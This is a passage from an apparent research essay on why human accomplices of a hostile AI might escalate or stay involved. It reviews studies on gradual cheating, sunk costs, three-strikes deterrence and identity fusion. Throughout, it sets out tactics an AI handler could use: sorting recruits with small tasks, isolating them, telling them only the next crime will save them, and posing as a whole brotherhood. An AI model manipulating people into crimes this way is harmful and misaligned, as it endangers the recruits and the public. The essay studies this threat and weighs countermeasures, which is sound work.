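The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* (2015) describes four experiments in which David Welsh and colleagues compared gradual with sudden temptation to cheat. In one, 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes let the researchers check later who had taken too much.

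Welsh and colleagues paid some students $0.25 per correct answer, then $1, then $2.50. Others earned nothing for two rounds and then $2.50, and a third group earned $2.50 throughout. Students whose pay rose gradually cheated at about twice the rate of the others. Welsh and colleagues think small thefts are easier to excuse, and that people already have those excuses when the sums get larger.

*The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) examined repeated dishonesty. Participants saw pictures of jars of pennies and advised a partner on how much money was in each. Their exaggerations grew over 60 rounds when exaggerating would earn them more, but not when it would help the partner at their own expense. Brain scans of 25 people suggested that they got used to lying. The response to dishonesty weakened in areas linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala, and a sharper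 drop predicted a larger increase in the next lie.

The experiment shows that selfish lies grew with practice, but it doesn't show that starting small was the reason, because nobody assigned the participants to begin with small or large lies. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that benefited only the partner did not grow. An accomplice who lies for an AI's cause and gains nothing from it may therefore be less likely to escalate in this way than one who lies for money.

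Other researchers have found no such effect, or the opposite one. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied bribery in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students in the first study played company bosses bidding for a contract. Some could bribe an official with a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in every later round. Others had to start with a banquet, which gave an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and could add the holiday afterwards. The total cost was the same. In this study and three more, people were more likely to give the severe bribe when they could do it in one step.

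The results may differ because the steps felt different to the students. Welsh's students did the same thing in each round while the researchers raised the pay. Köbis's students had to decide to be corrupt twice if they wanted to bribe gradually, and each decision was another chance to stop. If this is right, a handler's gradual escalation works only as long as the accomplice doesn't notice the steps.

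In *Is Dishonesty Persistent?*, Belot and van de Ven (2019) tested whether people keep lying when they gain less from it. Students played sellers who each drew a card showing whether their product was good or bad, then talked to a buyer. At high stakes, a seller earned €30 if the buyer believed the product was good and nothing otherwise. At low stakes, the difference was €6. Sellers who began at high stakes lied about their bad products 87% of the time, but 27% of the time once the stakes fell. Sellers who began at low stakes lied 48% of the time. A second experiment suggested that some of the drop happened because lying becomes rarer over time. Either way, having lied often at high stakes did not make sellers keep lying as often when lying earned them less.

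This is the closest laboratory parallel to the man whose payments for leasing servers stop after six months, and it suggests he would then stop leasing them. But sellers in a game have no reason to fear what happens when they stop lying, as he might when he stops helping.

Lying also does not reliably increase with repetition. Belot and van de Ven cite a review of 90 studies in which people privately observed something like a die roll and reported the result for money. When people did this repeatedly, their lying showed no clear trend. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, dishonesty if anything declined over the first experiment. The researchers suspected that their result differed from Garrett's because of how they paid participants. Their participants earned money on every correct trial, so they might have got used to the reward as well as to the lying.

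Dishonesty research as a whole also has a credibility problem. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) analysed 286 results from 99 articles. About 69% were statistically significant, but Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including unpublished ones, would be significant. About 38% of the significant results would be expected to replicate if the experiments were repeated exactly. These figures don't show that any particular experiment is wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on a study with about 24 students per group, such as Welsh's.

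### Do the steps change people or sort them?

Even if all these results were solid, agreeing to put up a yard sign would still be very different from committing arson. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found that the foot-in-the-door effect occurs only when the request is prosocial, meaning that it helps others. A handler could try to present a break-in as a rescue or a leak as whistleblowing, but that gets harder as the crimes get worse. The experiments were also short. Freedman and Fraser made two requests and Welsh had three rounds, while Milgram's 30 steps took less than an hour. A real accomplice might have months between tasks to rationalise what he has done, or to talk to someone close to him about it.

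The biggest difference is that people can drop out. Suppose an AI offers 1,000 people five tasks, each more serious than the last, and 600 do the first, 300 the second, 120 the third, 50 the fourth and 20 the fifth, which is a burglary. An investigator who interviewed the 20 burglars would hear 20 stories of ordinary people who started with a harmless errand and went further and further. But everyone might have had a fixed limit from the start, in which case the same 20 would have agreed to the burglary if the AI had asked for it first.

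Starting with small requests would help the AI even if it made no one more willing to commit a serious crime. If the AI asked 1,000 strangers to commit a burglary, some of the 980 who refused would call the police. Hardly anyone reports a request to photograph a building. Small tasks let a handler find the few willing people with little effort and without alarming the rest, and an AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once could work with a very low success rate. So evidence that criminal handlers start small does not show that small tasks make people more willing to commit serious crimes.

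Randomly assigning people to a series of small requests or a direct request could show whether the steps change people or only sort them. If they only sort people, the same share of everyone approached should commit the final act either way. Freedman and Fraser ran experiments of this kind and found that small requests did change what people agreed to. Separate studies of cheating by Welsh and Köbis made similar comparisons and got opposite results.

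For serious crimes, a chance interruption could serve as a natural experiment. If a messaging platform closed a handler's account without warning, some recruits who had joined at the same time and were equally willing would happen to have done four tasks and others only two. Investigators could see whether those who had done four were slower to cooperate with them or quicker to accept work from a new handler. They would need the handler's full message history, including messages to people who refused, because court records leave those people out.

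Escalating requests can also change people and sort them at the same time. *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior* reports that finding excuses after a misdeed leads to further misdeeds mainly among people who care less about being moral. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, paid 36 students more for reporting that most of the dots on a screen were on the right, whether or not this was true. By the end, 19 were giving the better-paid answer every time, and they answered faster once they had begun doing so. The other 17 never reached that point. A series of escalating requests may therefore change some people a great deal while leaving others as they were, and a handler would keep the people who changed.

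Escalating requests may produce compliance more than commitment. Agreeing to put up a huge road-safety sign does not show that someone has become passionate about road safety. If the accomplices who remain are people who find it hard to say no, some may find it equally hard to refuse a detective. This is speculation, but if it is right, they would be easier to win back than people who had come to believe in the cause.

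### What interrupts escalation

Escalation depends on each step seeming like the last, so a step that is clearly different should make it easier to stop. Milgram's obedience experiments suggest that it does, since participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be released. That signal came from the victim rather than from a rule, and an AI's accomplices may never meet a victim who can object. A bank or cloud provider could create a similar stopping point with a rule, for example by requiring anyone who leases servers to state who will control them. Someone who had drifted into helping an AI would then have to lie about who controls the servers.

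General appeals to honesty have a poor record. A well-known study found that people report more truthfully if they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The original researchers later helped run the six experiments in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which found no such effect among nearly 5,800 people. When 25 laboratories asked people to recall the Ten Commandments before a test, this did not reduce cheating either.

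Thinking about consequences looks more promising. In one of Welsh's experiments, students who had just thought about risks and bad outcomes did not slide into cheating. Reeck and Ariely found that making people's self-interest more obvious to them reduced the number who moved to constant cheating. Both results come from the literature that Bartoš distrusts, so they need further testing before they can be considered remedies.

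A pause might give people time to reconsider. Milgram's participants had no such pause, because the experimenter told them to continue whenever they hesitated. Reeck and Ariely note that adding a moment of decision can curb eating and spending, but a delay between crimes could also give an accomplice time to find excuses. The effect probably depends on what he does with the time and whom he talks to.

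In Milgram's laboratory, other people's behavior strongly affected whether participants continued. In one version, two actors posed as fellow participants and helped to run the test. One walked out at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only four of the 40 participants continued to the end. In another version, an actor gave the shocks while the participant did only the paperwork, and 37 of 40 stayed until the end. In a third, two experimenters disagreed in front of the participant about whether to go on, and none of the 20 participants went more than one step further.

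An AI handler could deal with each accomplice separately, so that none of them saw another quit. Someone trying to reach the accomplices could counter this by publicising stories of people who stopped halfway.

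## Sunk costs and having nothing left to lose

An accomplice who hears about people who stopped halfway may answer that he is in too deep. He could mean that he doesn't want a year of work and risk to be wasted, which is usually a bad reason to go on. He could also mean that he already faces a long sentence and has little more to lose. That can be a sound calculation, and telling him to disregard his past effort won't change it.

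### Throwing good money after bad

Economists hold that only future costs and benefits should affect a decision. Suppose a man has spent $20,000 fitting out a server room for an AI. Finishing it would cost another $5,000, and the room would then earn him $3,000. He should stop, because finishing would lose him another $2,000. This would be true whether he had already spent $200 or $200,000, since that money is gone either way.

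People often let sunk costs influence their decisions. In the best-known demonstration, Arkes and Blumer (1985, *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*) had a university theatre in Ohio sell season tickets at three prices. After buyers asked for a ticket, the seller either charged them the normal $15 or announced a discount of $2 or $7, in an order the researchers had randomised. Among the 54 people analysed, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 for the $2 discount and 3.29 for the $7 discount. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

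The result is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect over the whole season. The difference in the first half passed the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Oddly, saving $2 had as much effect as saving $7.

Arkes and Blumer got a much bigger effect with an imaginary company. They asked 48 students whether they would spend the last 10% of a research budget on finishing a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a competitor had just started selling a better one, and 41 said yes. Only 10 of 60 students would put $1 million into the project when it had not yet begun.

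But someone who considered only future costs and benefits could give both answers. In the first version, $1 million buys a plane that is otherwise finished, while in the second it has to pay for a whole plane. Arkes and Blumer raised the price in the second version to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes, but a finished plane for $1 million is still a better bargain than one for $10 million. A handler could exploit this without deceiving anyone, because if accomplices do the hard preparation first, the last step really does require little compared with what it achieves.

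Arkes and Blumer think people keep going mainly because they don't want to seem wasteful. In a purer test of this, they asked students to imagine having cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 said they would eat the $5 dinner and only two said they would eat the $3 one.

### Who made the first decision

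An accomplice has usually chosen to take part, and that choice might make it harder to stop. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to play a financial executive. Some decided which of two divisions of a company should get $10 million for research, while others learned that a predecessor had decided. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division about $9 million on average.

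Staw called this escalation of commitment and explained it as self-justification. People who put more money into a bad choice can go on believing it was a good one.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) reran only the condition in which participants were responsible for a bad result, and these participants either cut the division's share or split the money about equally. Michał Białek and two colleagues (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave a Polish translation of Staw's task to 365 people, about one and a half times as many as in the original. Participants put more money into divisions that were doing well, regardless of who had chosen them. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment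 to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss.

In the original experiment, Staw had the responsible students write a short defence of their first choice, a step Białek and colleagues left out of the Polish experiment. If writing the defence produced the effect, Staw's result resembles the essay experiments on cognitive dissonance, and an accomplice may stay because he argued for his choice rather than because he made it.

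The selection effect is another possible explanation. A student who picks a division presumably thinks it is the better one, while a student who inherits a predecessor's choice may have preferred the other. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues argued in 2009 that these preferences, rather than a need for self-justification, explain why people who made the original choice invest more. On this view, the man who volunteered to lease servers carries on because he liked the idea from the start.

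Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled several decades of research on what drives escalation. They found that people escalated more when they had already spent more money and time, and when they were personally responsible for the first decision. This meta-analysis is broader evidence than any single experiment, but faults in the original studies also affect its results, and most of the careful replications came later.

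### Small stakes and real ones

The sunk-cost effect has held up better than Staw's finding on responsibility. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results and found a moderate average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The effect was 0.58 for using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for putting more into an unfinished project, though the difference could be due to chance. They calculated that it would take 148 further results of zero to bring the average down to 0.2, which is reassuring only if the published results are sound.

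People felt less bound to use a ticket the longer ago they had bought it, but they became more likely to continue a project after a long delay. An accomplice's work for an AI is more like a project, so waiting for the feeling of investment to fade may be a poor plan.

Accomplices often invest effort rather than money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated three earlier experiments with 821 Americans. In one scenario, time already spent mattered less than money already spent, as the original researcher had found. In another, both had an effect, although the original researcher had found none for time.

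Nearly all of this research asks people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. The sunk cost effect is less dependable when something real is at stake. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players who had paid to sail to an island mostly ignored that cost when deciding whether to keep digging for treasure. In a field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found that the same people showed the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse when they had to act.

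On the other side, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work for a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse ticket. The researchers attribute around a third of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own. That leaves perhaps 15% who kept it because of the work, so sunk costs may discourage a minority of accomplices fairly strongly from leaving but have little effect on most.

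Some apparent cases of the sunk cost fallacy may not be errors. Gwern Branwen's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples mostly come from organisations, where competition and other non-psychological causes probably explain them. A manager who would lose her job if she cancelled a project has a good reason to continue it, even if the company doesn't. Accomplices can be in a similar position.

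### A calculation that looks like the error

Suppose an accomplice will get 10 years in prison if he stops now. His handler wants him to commit one more crime, which would destroy much of the evidence. If he commits it, he has a 30% chance of escaping punishment and a 70% chance of getting 12 years. His expected sentence is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 years, which is 1.6 years less than if he stops.

An accomplice who has done terrible things and does one more for a chance of escaping punishment is following the economists' rule to ignore sunk costs and weigh only what lies ahead. If the venture is going badly, he may look like someone throwing good money after bad, but he has yet to serve the sentence for his past crimes. The prospect of that sentence keeps him from leaving. A newcomer who refused the same job would face no sentence, so the chance of escape would be worth nothing to him.

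Committing the extra crime lowers his expected sentence, because the 30% chance of escape takes 3 years off the original 10, while the 70% chance of two more years adds only 1.4. In general, if stopping means S years and getting caught after another crime means T years, continuing lowers the expected sentence whenever the chance of escape is greater than 1 − S/T. Here that threshold is 1 − 10/12, or about 17%.

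| Sentence for stopping | Sentence if caught after one more crime | Expected sentence for continuing | Lower expected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 years | 8.4 years | Continue |
| 10 years | 15 years | 10.5 years | Stop |
| 8 years | 12 years | 8.4 years | Stop |

The illustration leaves out conscience, which may matter more to him than 1.6 years. It also assumes he is certain to be punished if he stops. If he had the same 30% chance of getting away with it by going quiet, his expected sentence would be 7 years, and another crime would raise it. So a handler would want him to believe that only the next job can save him, whether or not that is true.

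The accomplice's attitude to risk could keep him going even when continuing means more prison on average. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer use this to explain why people who have lost money take long shots to win it back. Suppose that a sentence feels as bad as the square root of its length. Ten certain years then score 3.16, while a 70% chance of 15 years scores 0.7 × 3.87, or 2.71. He would take the gamble, although it averages 10.5 years, and would go on taking it until the longer sentence reached about 20 years. The square root is only an example, but it suggests that a penalty large enough to deter someone who wants the shortest average sentence might not deter someone who already expects to go to prison.

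### When another crime costs nothing extra

In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria warned that if the law punishes two crimes equally, nothing deters people from the worse one when it brings a greater advantage. The economist George Stigler took up the point in a 1970 article, *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, noting that a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. He used the term marginal deterrence for the extra discouragement that comes from punishing a worse crime more heavily. There is none left once someone faces the maximum penalty. A person who already faces life in prison can't serve a second life sentence, so the threat of a longer sentence gives them no reason to avoid further crimes.

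Accomplices can reach the point where another crime adds little to their punishment well before they face life in prison. Courts often let offenders serve several sentences at the same time, so a fifth burglary may add little to the prison time for the first four. But each new crime is still another chance to leave fingerprints, and it may make the police look harder.

American three-strikes laws, which impose very long sentences on people with earlier serious convictions, offer a partial test. Radha Iyengar found in a 2008 working paper that California's version made offenders who already had two strikes about 28% less likely to commit crimes. However, their probability of committing a violent crime rose by 9 percentage points, as one would expect if a third strike brought about the same sentence for a theft as for a robbery. Some of that rise may have another explanation. If the law mainly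 deterred petty thieves, the people still committing crimes would have been a more violent group.

Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody reported in 2001 that homicides rose by 10–12% in the short run in states with three-strikes laws, and suggested that some offenders were killing witnesses. That increase seems large given how few people faced a third strike, and states that passed these laws may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The direction of both results fits Beccaria's warning, but neither gives a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

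Many offenders also don't know what sentence they face, and people can't respond to a penalty they haven't heard of. An AI handler could tell each accomplice exactly what penalties the law sets for everything he has done, or exaggerate them.

### Leaders who fight on

The same reasoning may explain why some rulers keep fighting wars they are losing. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans compared how different kinds of leader fare after a defeat. Democratic leaders usually lose office but keep their freedom. Dictators can often survive a modest defeat by repressing their opponents. Leaders of regimes in between are too weak to repress their opponents this way, and they risk exile, prison or death whether they lose narrowly or disastrously, so they have reason to gamble on winning.

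Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War. Its leaders feared that a disappointing peace would bring down the regime, so they did not reduce their demands as the country's prospects worsened. Early in 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, although they knew it would probably bring the United States into the war.

Sarah Croco found a related pattern in 2011. She counted leaders as culpable if they had been in power when the war began or had political ties to someone who was. Culpable leaders who lost tended to be punished at home, while leaders who lost someone else's war were mostly spared. The culpable ones also ended their wars on better terms, which fits the idea that they held out for longer. But they might have held out from pride as well as fear of punishment. A successor doesn't have the predecessor's mistake to defend or punishment to avoid, so a change of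 leader can't show which motive was prolonging the war.

Daniel Krcmaric (2018) studied whether rulers went into exile. Exile used to be fairly safe, even for rulers responsible for atrocities. That changed around 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. Before then, rulers responsible for atrocities were about as likely to flee abroad as other rulers. Afterwards, they were about six times less likely to. If these rulers were simply more stubborn, the difference should have existed before 1998 too. Other things also changed in the 1990s, but this is some of the best evidence that fear of punishment, and not just commitment, keeps people from giving up.

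A man with a false lease can do far less to improve his odds than a president with an army. He may still believe that if the AI wins, nobody will be left to prosecute him. That would give him a reason to want it to win even if he had come to hate it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Explaining the sunk-cost rule to an accomplice probably won't help much. Arkes and Blumer found that economics students who had learned about sunk costs that semester did no better on one of their scenarios than students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues found no clear benefit from economic training across many studies.

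Organisations are sometimes advised to hand a failing project to someone who did not start it. Kenneth Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation, rather than on students, and found conditional support for it. An accomplice can't hand his situation to someone else, but he can look at it as an outsider would. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar project as another company's, the share of participants who would finish it fell from 85% to 64%. A lawyer or a sister could ask him what he would advise a friend who had the same debts and charges but no memory of the past year.

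A stopping rule lets people decide when to quit while they have less to defend. In experiments published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people escalated less if they had decided in advance to change course if they missed a minimum target. Someone who has just begun running errands for an AI could decide to quit if anyone gets hurt, and tell a friend about that decision. The rule is little use to someone who is already heavily involved, and a handler who learned of it could hide the injuries.

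None of these remedies would move the man who faces 10 years. Someone new to the decision would arrive at the same 8.4 and might advise him to go on. A different penalty would change his mind, either a shorter sentence for stopping or a longer one for continuing. The longer sentence has a drawback, because once he has committed the extra crime, he faces it himself and has even less reason to stop. Leniency for those who come forward avoids that problem.

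A rescuer could find out which remedy an accomplice needs by asking whether he would leave at once if all the charges disappeared.

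## Identity fusion with a group, a cause or an AI

Some accomplices would stay even if every charge against them were dropped, because the cause has become part of who they are. Psychologists call this feeling of oneness identity fusion. William Swann and Ángel Gómez began developing the idea in 2005, while trying to understand the people behind the September 11 attacks and the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

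Researchers have plenty of evidence that fused people say they would make great sacrifices, but much less on whether past sacrifices, let alone past crimes, create or deepen fusion. That effect is how fusion would keep accomplices from leaving.

### A self that stays switched on

Ordinary identification with a group is common and fairly mild. In the classic theory, people who act as group members put their personal identity aside and see one another as interchangeable. Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024), in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, argue that fused people keep their personal identity active and act on it for the group. They feel that they and the group make each other stronger. They also care about other members as individuals, much as they would about relatives. Strongly fused gang members in prison, for example, often call the gang their family. On this view, fused people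 defend the group as naturally as they would protect their own bodies.

If the self and the group are joined in this way, disturbing one should affect the other. In several experiments, feedback that contradicted how people saw their own personal qualities made strongly fused people more willing to fight and die for their group, but did not have this effect on weakly fused people. Exercise had a similar effect. After sprinting or playing dodgeball, strongly fused high school students gave more of their own money to a group member in need.

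The distinction between identifying with a cause and being fused with it matters most when the cause is losing. After the 2008 elections in the United States and Spain, supporters who merely identified with the losing party distanced themselves from the defeat, but fused supporters mourned it. An accomplice who only identified with an AI's movement might drift away after its first serious failure, while a fused one would take the failure personally and might try harder.

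### Circles, statements and a runaway trolley

The oldest measure of fusion is a set of pictures in which a small circle, the self, overlaps more and more with a large one, the group. People choose the picture that fits best, and the most fused choose the one with the small circle entirely inside the large one. On a later verbal scale, they rate how much they agree with seven statements, such as "I am one with my country" and "I make my country strong". In a third version, people drag the small circle across a screen.

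Swann, Gómez and colleagues combined the set of pictures with a sacrifice dilemma in a 2010 paper. They asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five other Spaniards, whom they could save only by jumping in front of it and dying. About three quarters of the strongly fused participants said they would jump, compared with about a quarter of the others. In a later study, asking for an immediate reaction made strongly fused Spaniards even more willing to die for Spaniards, though not for northern Europeans. If that also applies to real decisions, a fused accomplice would be more likely to agree to a sacrifice when a handler demands an answer at once.

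Of course, nobody in these experiments had to jump. Field researchers have tried to get closer to real sacrifice by studying people at war.

### Fighters in Libya and Iraq

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and three colleagues surveyed 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions during the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. Most had been civilians until that year. Nearly all felt fused with their families and their own battalions, and 96% with fighters in other battalions. Only 1% felt that way about Libyans who supported the revolution without joining a battalion. When asked which group they felt most connected with, 45% of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of the men who had provided support away from the fighting.

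Fighting side by side may have bound the men together. But as The Conversation's *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity* acknowledges, men who were already inclined to bond with the battalion may have been more likely to end up at the front. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have needed to measure the men's bonds before the fighting, or commanders would have had to assign men to the front at random.

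*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez and Atran, 2017) reports on 56 men who had fought the Islamic State around the Iraqi village of Kudilah. The men belonged to the Peshmerga (the forces of Iraq's Kurdish region), the Iraqi army or a Sunni Arab militia. All were fused with at least one group and held at least one value sacred, meaning they would not trade it for money or comfort. The researchers made them choose between their most important groups and their most important values, such as an independent Kurdistan. Among the fighters, 59% chose at least one value over their families. In a comparison study of 545 Spaniards, more than 77% chose family over their sacred value.

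The fighters who chose the value also said they would make greater sacrifices for it. So did the fighters who had been wounded, just over half of the sample. Gómez and Atran treat this as a sign that the men's answers matched their conduct, and it probably is. But it doesn't show whether being wounded made the men more devoted or their devotion led them to take the risks that got them wounded.

### Suffering together and seeming alike

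Whitehouse thinks fusion has two main causes. People fuse when they go through something terrible together, such as combat or a painful initiation, and when they believe they share an essence, as blood relatives do. Identical twins, for example, report more fusion with each other than fraternal twins do. Shared values can apparently have the same effect as shared blood, since reminding strongly fused people of either made their group feel more like family.

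The evidence on suffering has become more complicated. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues, 2025) tracked fusion through the Covid-19 pandemic in Spain and the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, using surveys of 22,826 Spaniards over six years and 1,479 Ukrainians in three rounds.

| Average fusion | Before | At the start of the crisis | Later |
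|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards with Spain (0–6) | 2.31 (2019) | 2.72 (2020) | 2.21 (2022) |
| Ukrainians with Ukraine (0–1) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.72 (eight months on) |
| Ukrainians with democracy (0–1) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 (eight months on) |

Fusion rose at the start of each crisis and then fell back to about its earlier level, even though the war in Ukraine was still going on. If crimes bind people in the same way, the effect may wear off unless new crimes renew it. But different people answered each round of the survey, so the averages can't show whether any one person's feelings rose and fell. Even the highest Spanish average is below the middle of the scale, which suggests a modest attachment to Spain rather than fusion.

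Bautista and colleagues also ran an experiment. Students who wrote about the worst months of the pandemic averaged 2.59 for fusion with Spain, and students who wrote about their last trip to work or school averaged 2.37. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but when calculated from the published averages, spreads and group sizes, it falls short of the usual threshold for significance, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

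Misery may not be necessary for fusion. Moving in rhythm with other people also increases it, and a study that followed students through university hazing found that good experiences predicted bonding, while bad ones did not. Combat can also leave people isolated and traumatised. Swann and colleagues favour self-verification as an explanation, meaning the experience of being seen by others as one sees oneself. In two experiments, people who were led to feel that their group saw them accurately became more fused with it. This also applies to unflattering views, so someone who thinks he is a failure may bond with people who agree.

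### Would committing a crime together count?

Two people who break into a laboratory at night share fear and danger, and afterwards a secret. Their experience resembles the ordeals Whitehouse describes, though it is milder than months of shelling. A crime can't create shared ancestry, but it could persuade the burglars that they share values most people lack. Each may also feel that only the other really knows them.

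All this assumes that the accomplice went through the ordeal with somebody else. If an AI sends one person to burgle a laboratory and another to rent the van, and they never meet, neither has shared an ordeal with anyone. The AI was not in the building and can't go to prison, but it could still tell the burglar that its developers will delete it if he fails, so that he believes they are in danger together.

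Swann and colleagues suggest that extreme acts for a group may reinforce fusion, because people judge how much the group means to them by what they have done for it. They cite no experiment that tests this, and the same idea did not explain the foot-in-the-door effect very well. Crimes could also weaken fusion. According to the chapter, the 2011 earthquake might have driven the people of Christchurch apart if they had looted one another's homes.

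Interviews with long-serving militants in Northern Ireland fit the binding account. *Staying Engaged in Terrorism* reports that hardship and isolation from outsiders helped join their personal identity to that of the group. But the interviewees had all stayed involved, some for decades, and members driven out by the same hardships would have described a different effect.

Investigators may be able to do better with an AI's accomplices, because so much of the relationship would be in writing. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* searched extremist groups' messages for signs of fusion, mainly family words such as "brothers". Someone with an accomplice's full chat history could check whether this language became more common after the first crime or had been just as common before. A rise would not prove that the crime strengthened the bond, which might have been growing anyway,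 but the absence of a rise would be evidence against it.

Past crimes can also keep a fused person from leaving without deepening the fusion. Gang members who committed crimes as part of their initiation may find that the people who used to welcome them no longer do, which leaves them with only the gang to belong to, whether or not they still love it.

### What the numbers can support

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. On average, support for extreme action on a group's behalf had a correlation of 0.50 with fusion and 0.37 with ordinary identification. If both scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 would mean that about two thirds of the more fused half of people were also in the half more supportive of extreme action. For identification, the share would be about 62%.

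Fusion predicts willingness somewhat better than identification does, but even that is open to dispute. The gap appeared in published studies but not in unpublished ones, although it held up among studies that measured both fusion and identification. One popular identification scale did about as well as the verbal fusion scale. It includes items such as "This [group]'s successes are my successes", so it may really measure fusion, or fusion may be strong identification under another name.

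The results also varied greatly between studies, and 64 of the 106 came from Spain. Several of the researchers who pooled the results had helped develop the theory, but they are frank about the problems. Nearly all the studies measured what people said they would do. Most measured people only once, so a third factor could have produced both the fusion and the willingness. Varmann and colleagues conclude that the average is probably inflated.

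People's actions can fall far short of what they say they would do. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* surveyed 83 people who were interested in fighting for a Kurdish militia, of whom only eight had joined it.

Strong fusion predicts support for violence mostly when the group seems to be under attack, and one study found the link only among people who thought violence was justified. A handler with fused accomplices would therefore have good reason to keep them afraid for the cause. An accomplice who had already convinced himself that his crimes were right would be easier to use this way.

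### Attachment to chatbots

People can fuse with things other than groups. Researchers have reported fusion with romantic partners, political leaders and brands, and even with Cecil, a lion whose killing by an American trophy hunter became international news. People who felt strongly fused with Cecil were more likely to have donated to a conservation organisation nine months later. An AI that talks to someone every day would seem easier to fuse with than a lion that never knew the person existed.

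Swann and colleagues expect people to fuse more readily with something that is clearly defined, consistent, and compatible with the rest of their identity. An AI could have a stable personality and adapt its account of its cause to each accomplice's values. It could also provide unlimited self-verification. In the interview study *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions said they felt that their thoughts were legitimate and that they understood themselves better. One said that putting feelings about identity and ethics into words for the AI had sharpened their view of the world.

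But people can be affirmed without being known, and if the theory is right, a chatbot that praises everyone should bind people less than one that remembers their faults. Affirmation doesn't necessarily isolate people, either. Another participant in the same study had become more confident and more eager for social contact since opening up to an AI.

Research on chatbots has mostly measured dependence and attachment, which can be quite different from fusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for rating how far users of AI systems have given up their own judgement. At the severe end are users who can't tell their own thoughts from the AI's, or whose self-worth depends completely on its responses. In fusion, by contrast, a person's own self is supposed to stay active and feel strong. Someone who can no longer tell which thoughts are their own has lost the sense of self that, according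 to the theory, drives fused people to act. Such a person might do as the AI told them while it was talking to them, but not know what to do without it.

Most users' bond with an AI seems to be weaker than either. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which users' ties to chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotion. Averages are a poor guide to rare cases, though, and the lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a chatbot user, alleges a far more intense attachment.

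The selection effect is a problem here too. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people were assigned to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assignments did not significantly affect loneliness or emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever version they had, and those who trusted it more and found it more appealing were more dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them dependent, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

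### Whom a lone accomplice could fuse with

Someone who works alone for an AI has no close group of comrades. *When group membership gets personal*, the original statement of the theory, allows for this by distinguishing local fusion, with people one knows, from extended fusion, in which people feel the same kind of tie to a large group of mostly strangers. Swann and his co-authors expect local fusion to be more robust, because members learn much more about each other through real contact.

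Fusion doesn't require meeting in person. Members of the neo-Nazi forum Iron March regularly called one another "brothers". An AI could put its accomplices in touch with each other online, but one of them might then talk to the police. It could avoid that risk by playing all the other members itself, so that the accomplice would feel fused with a brotherhood in which he was the only human.

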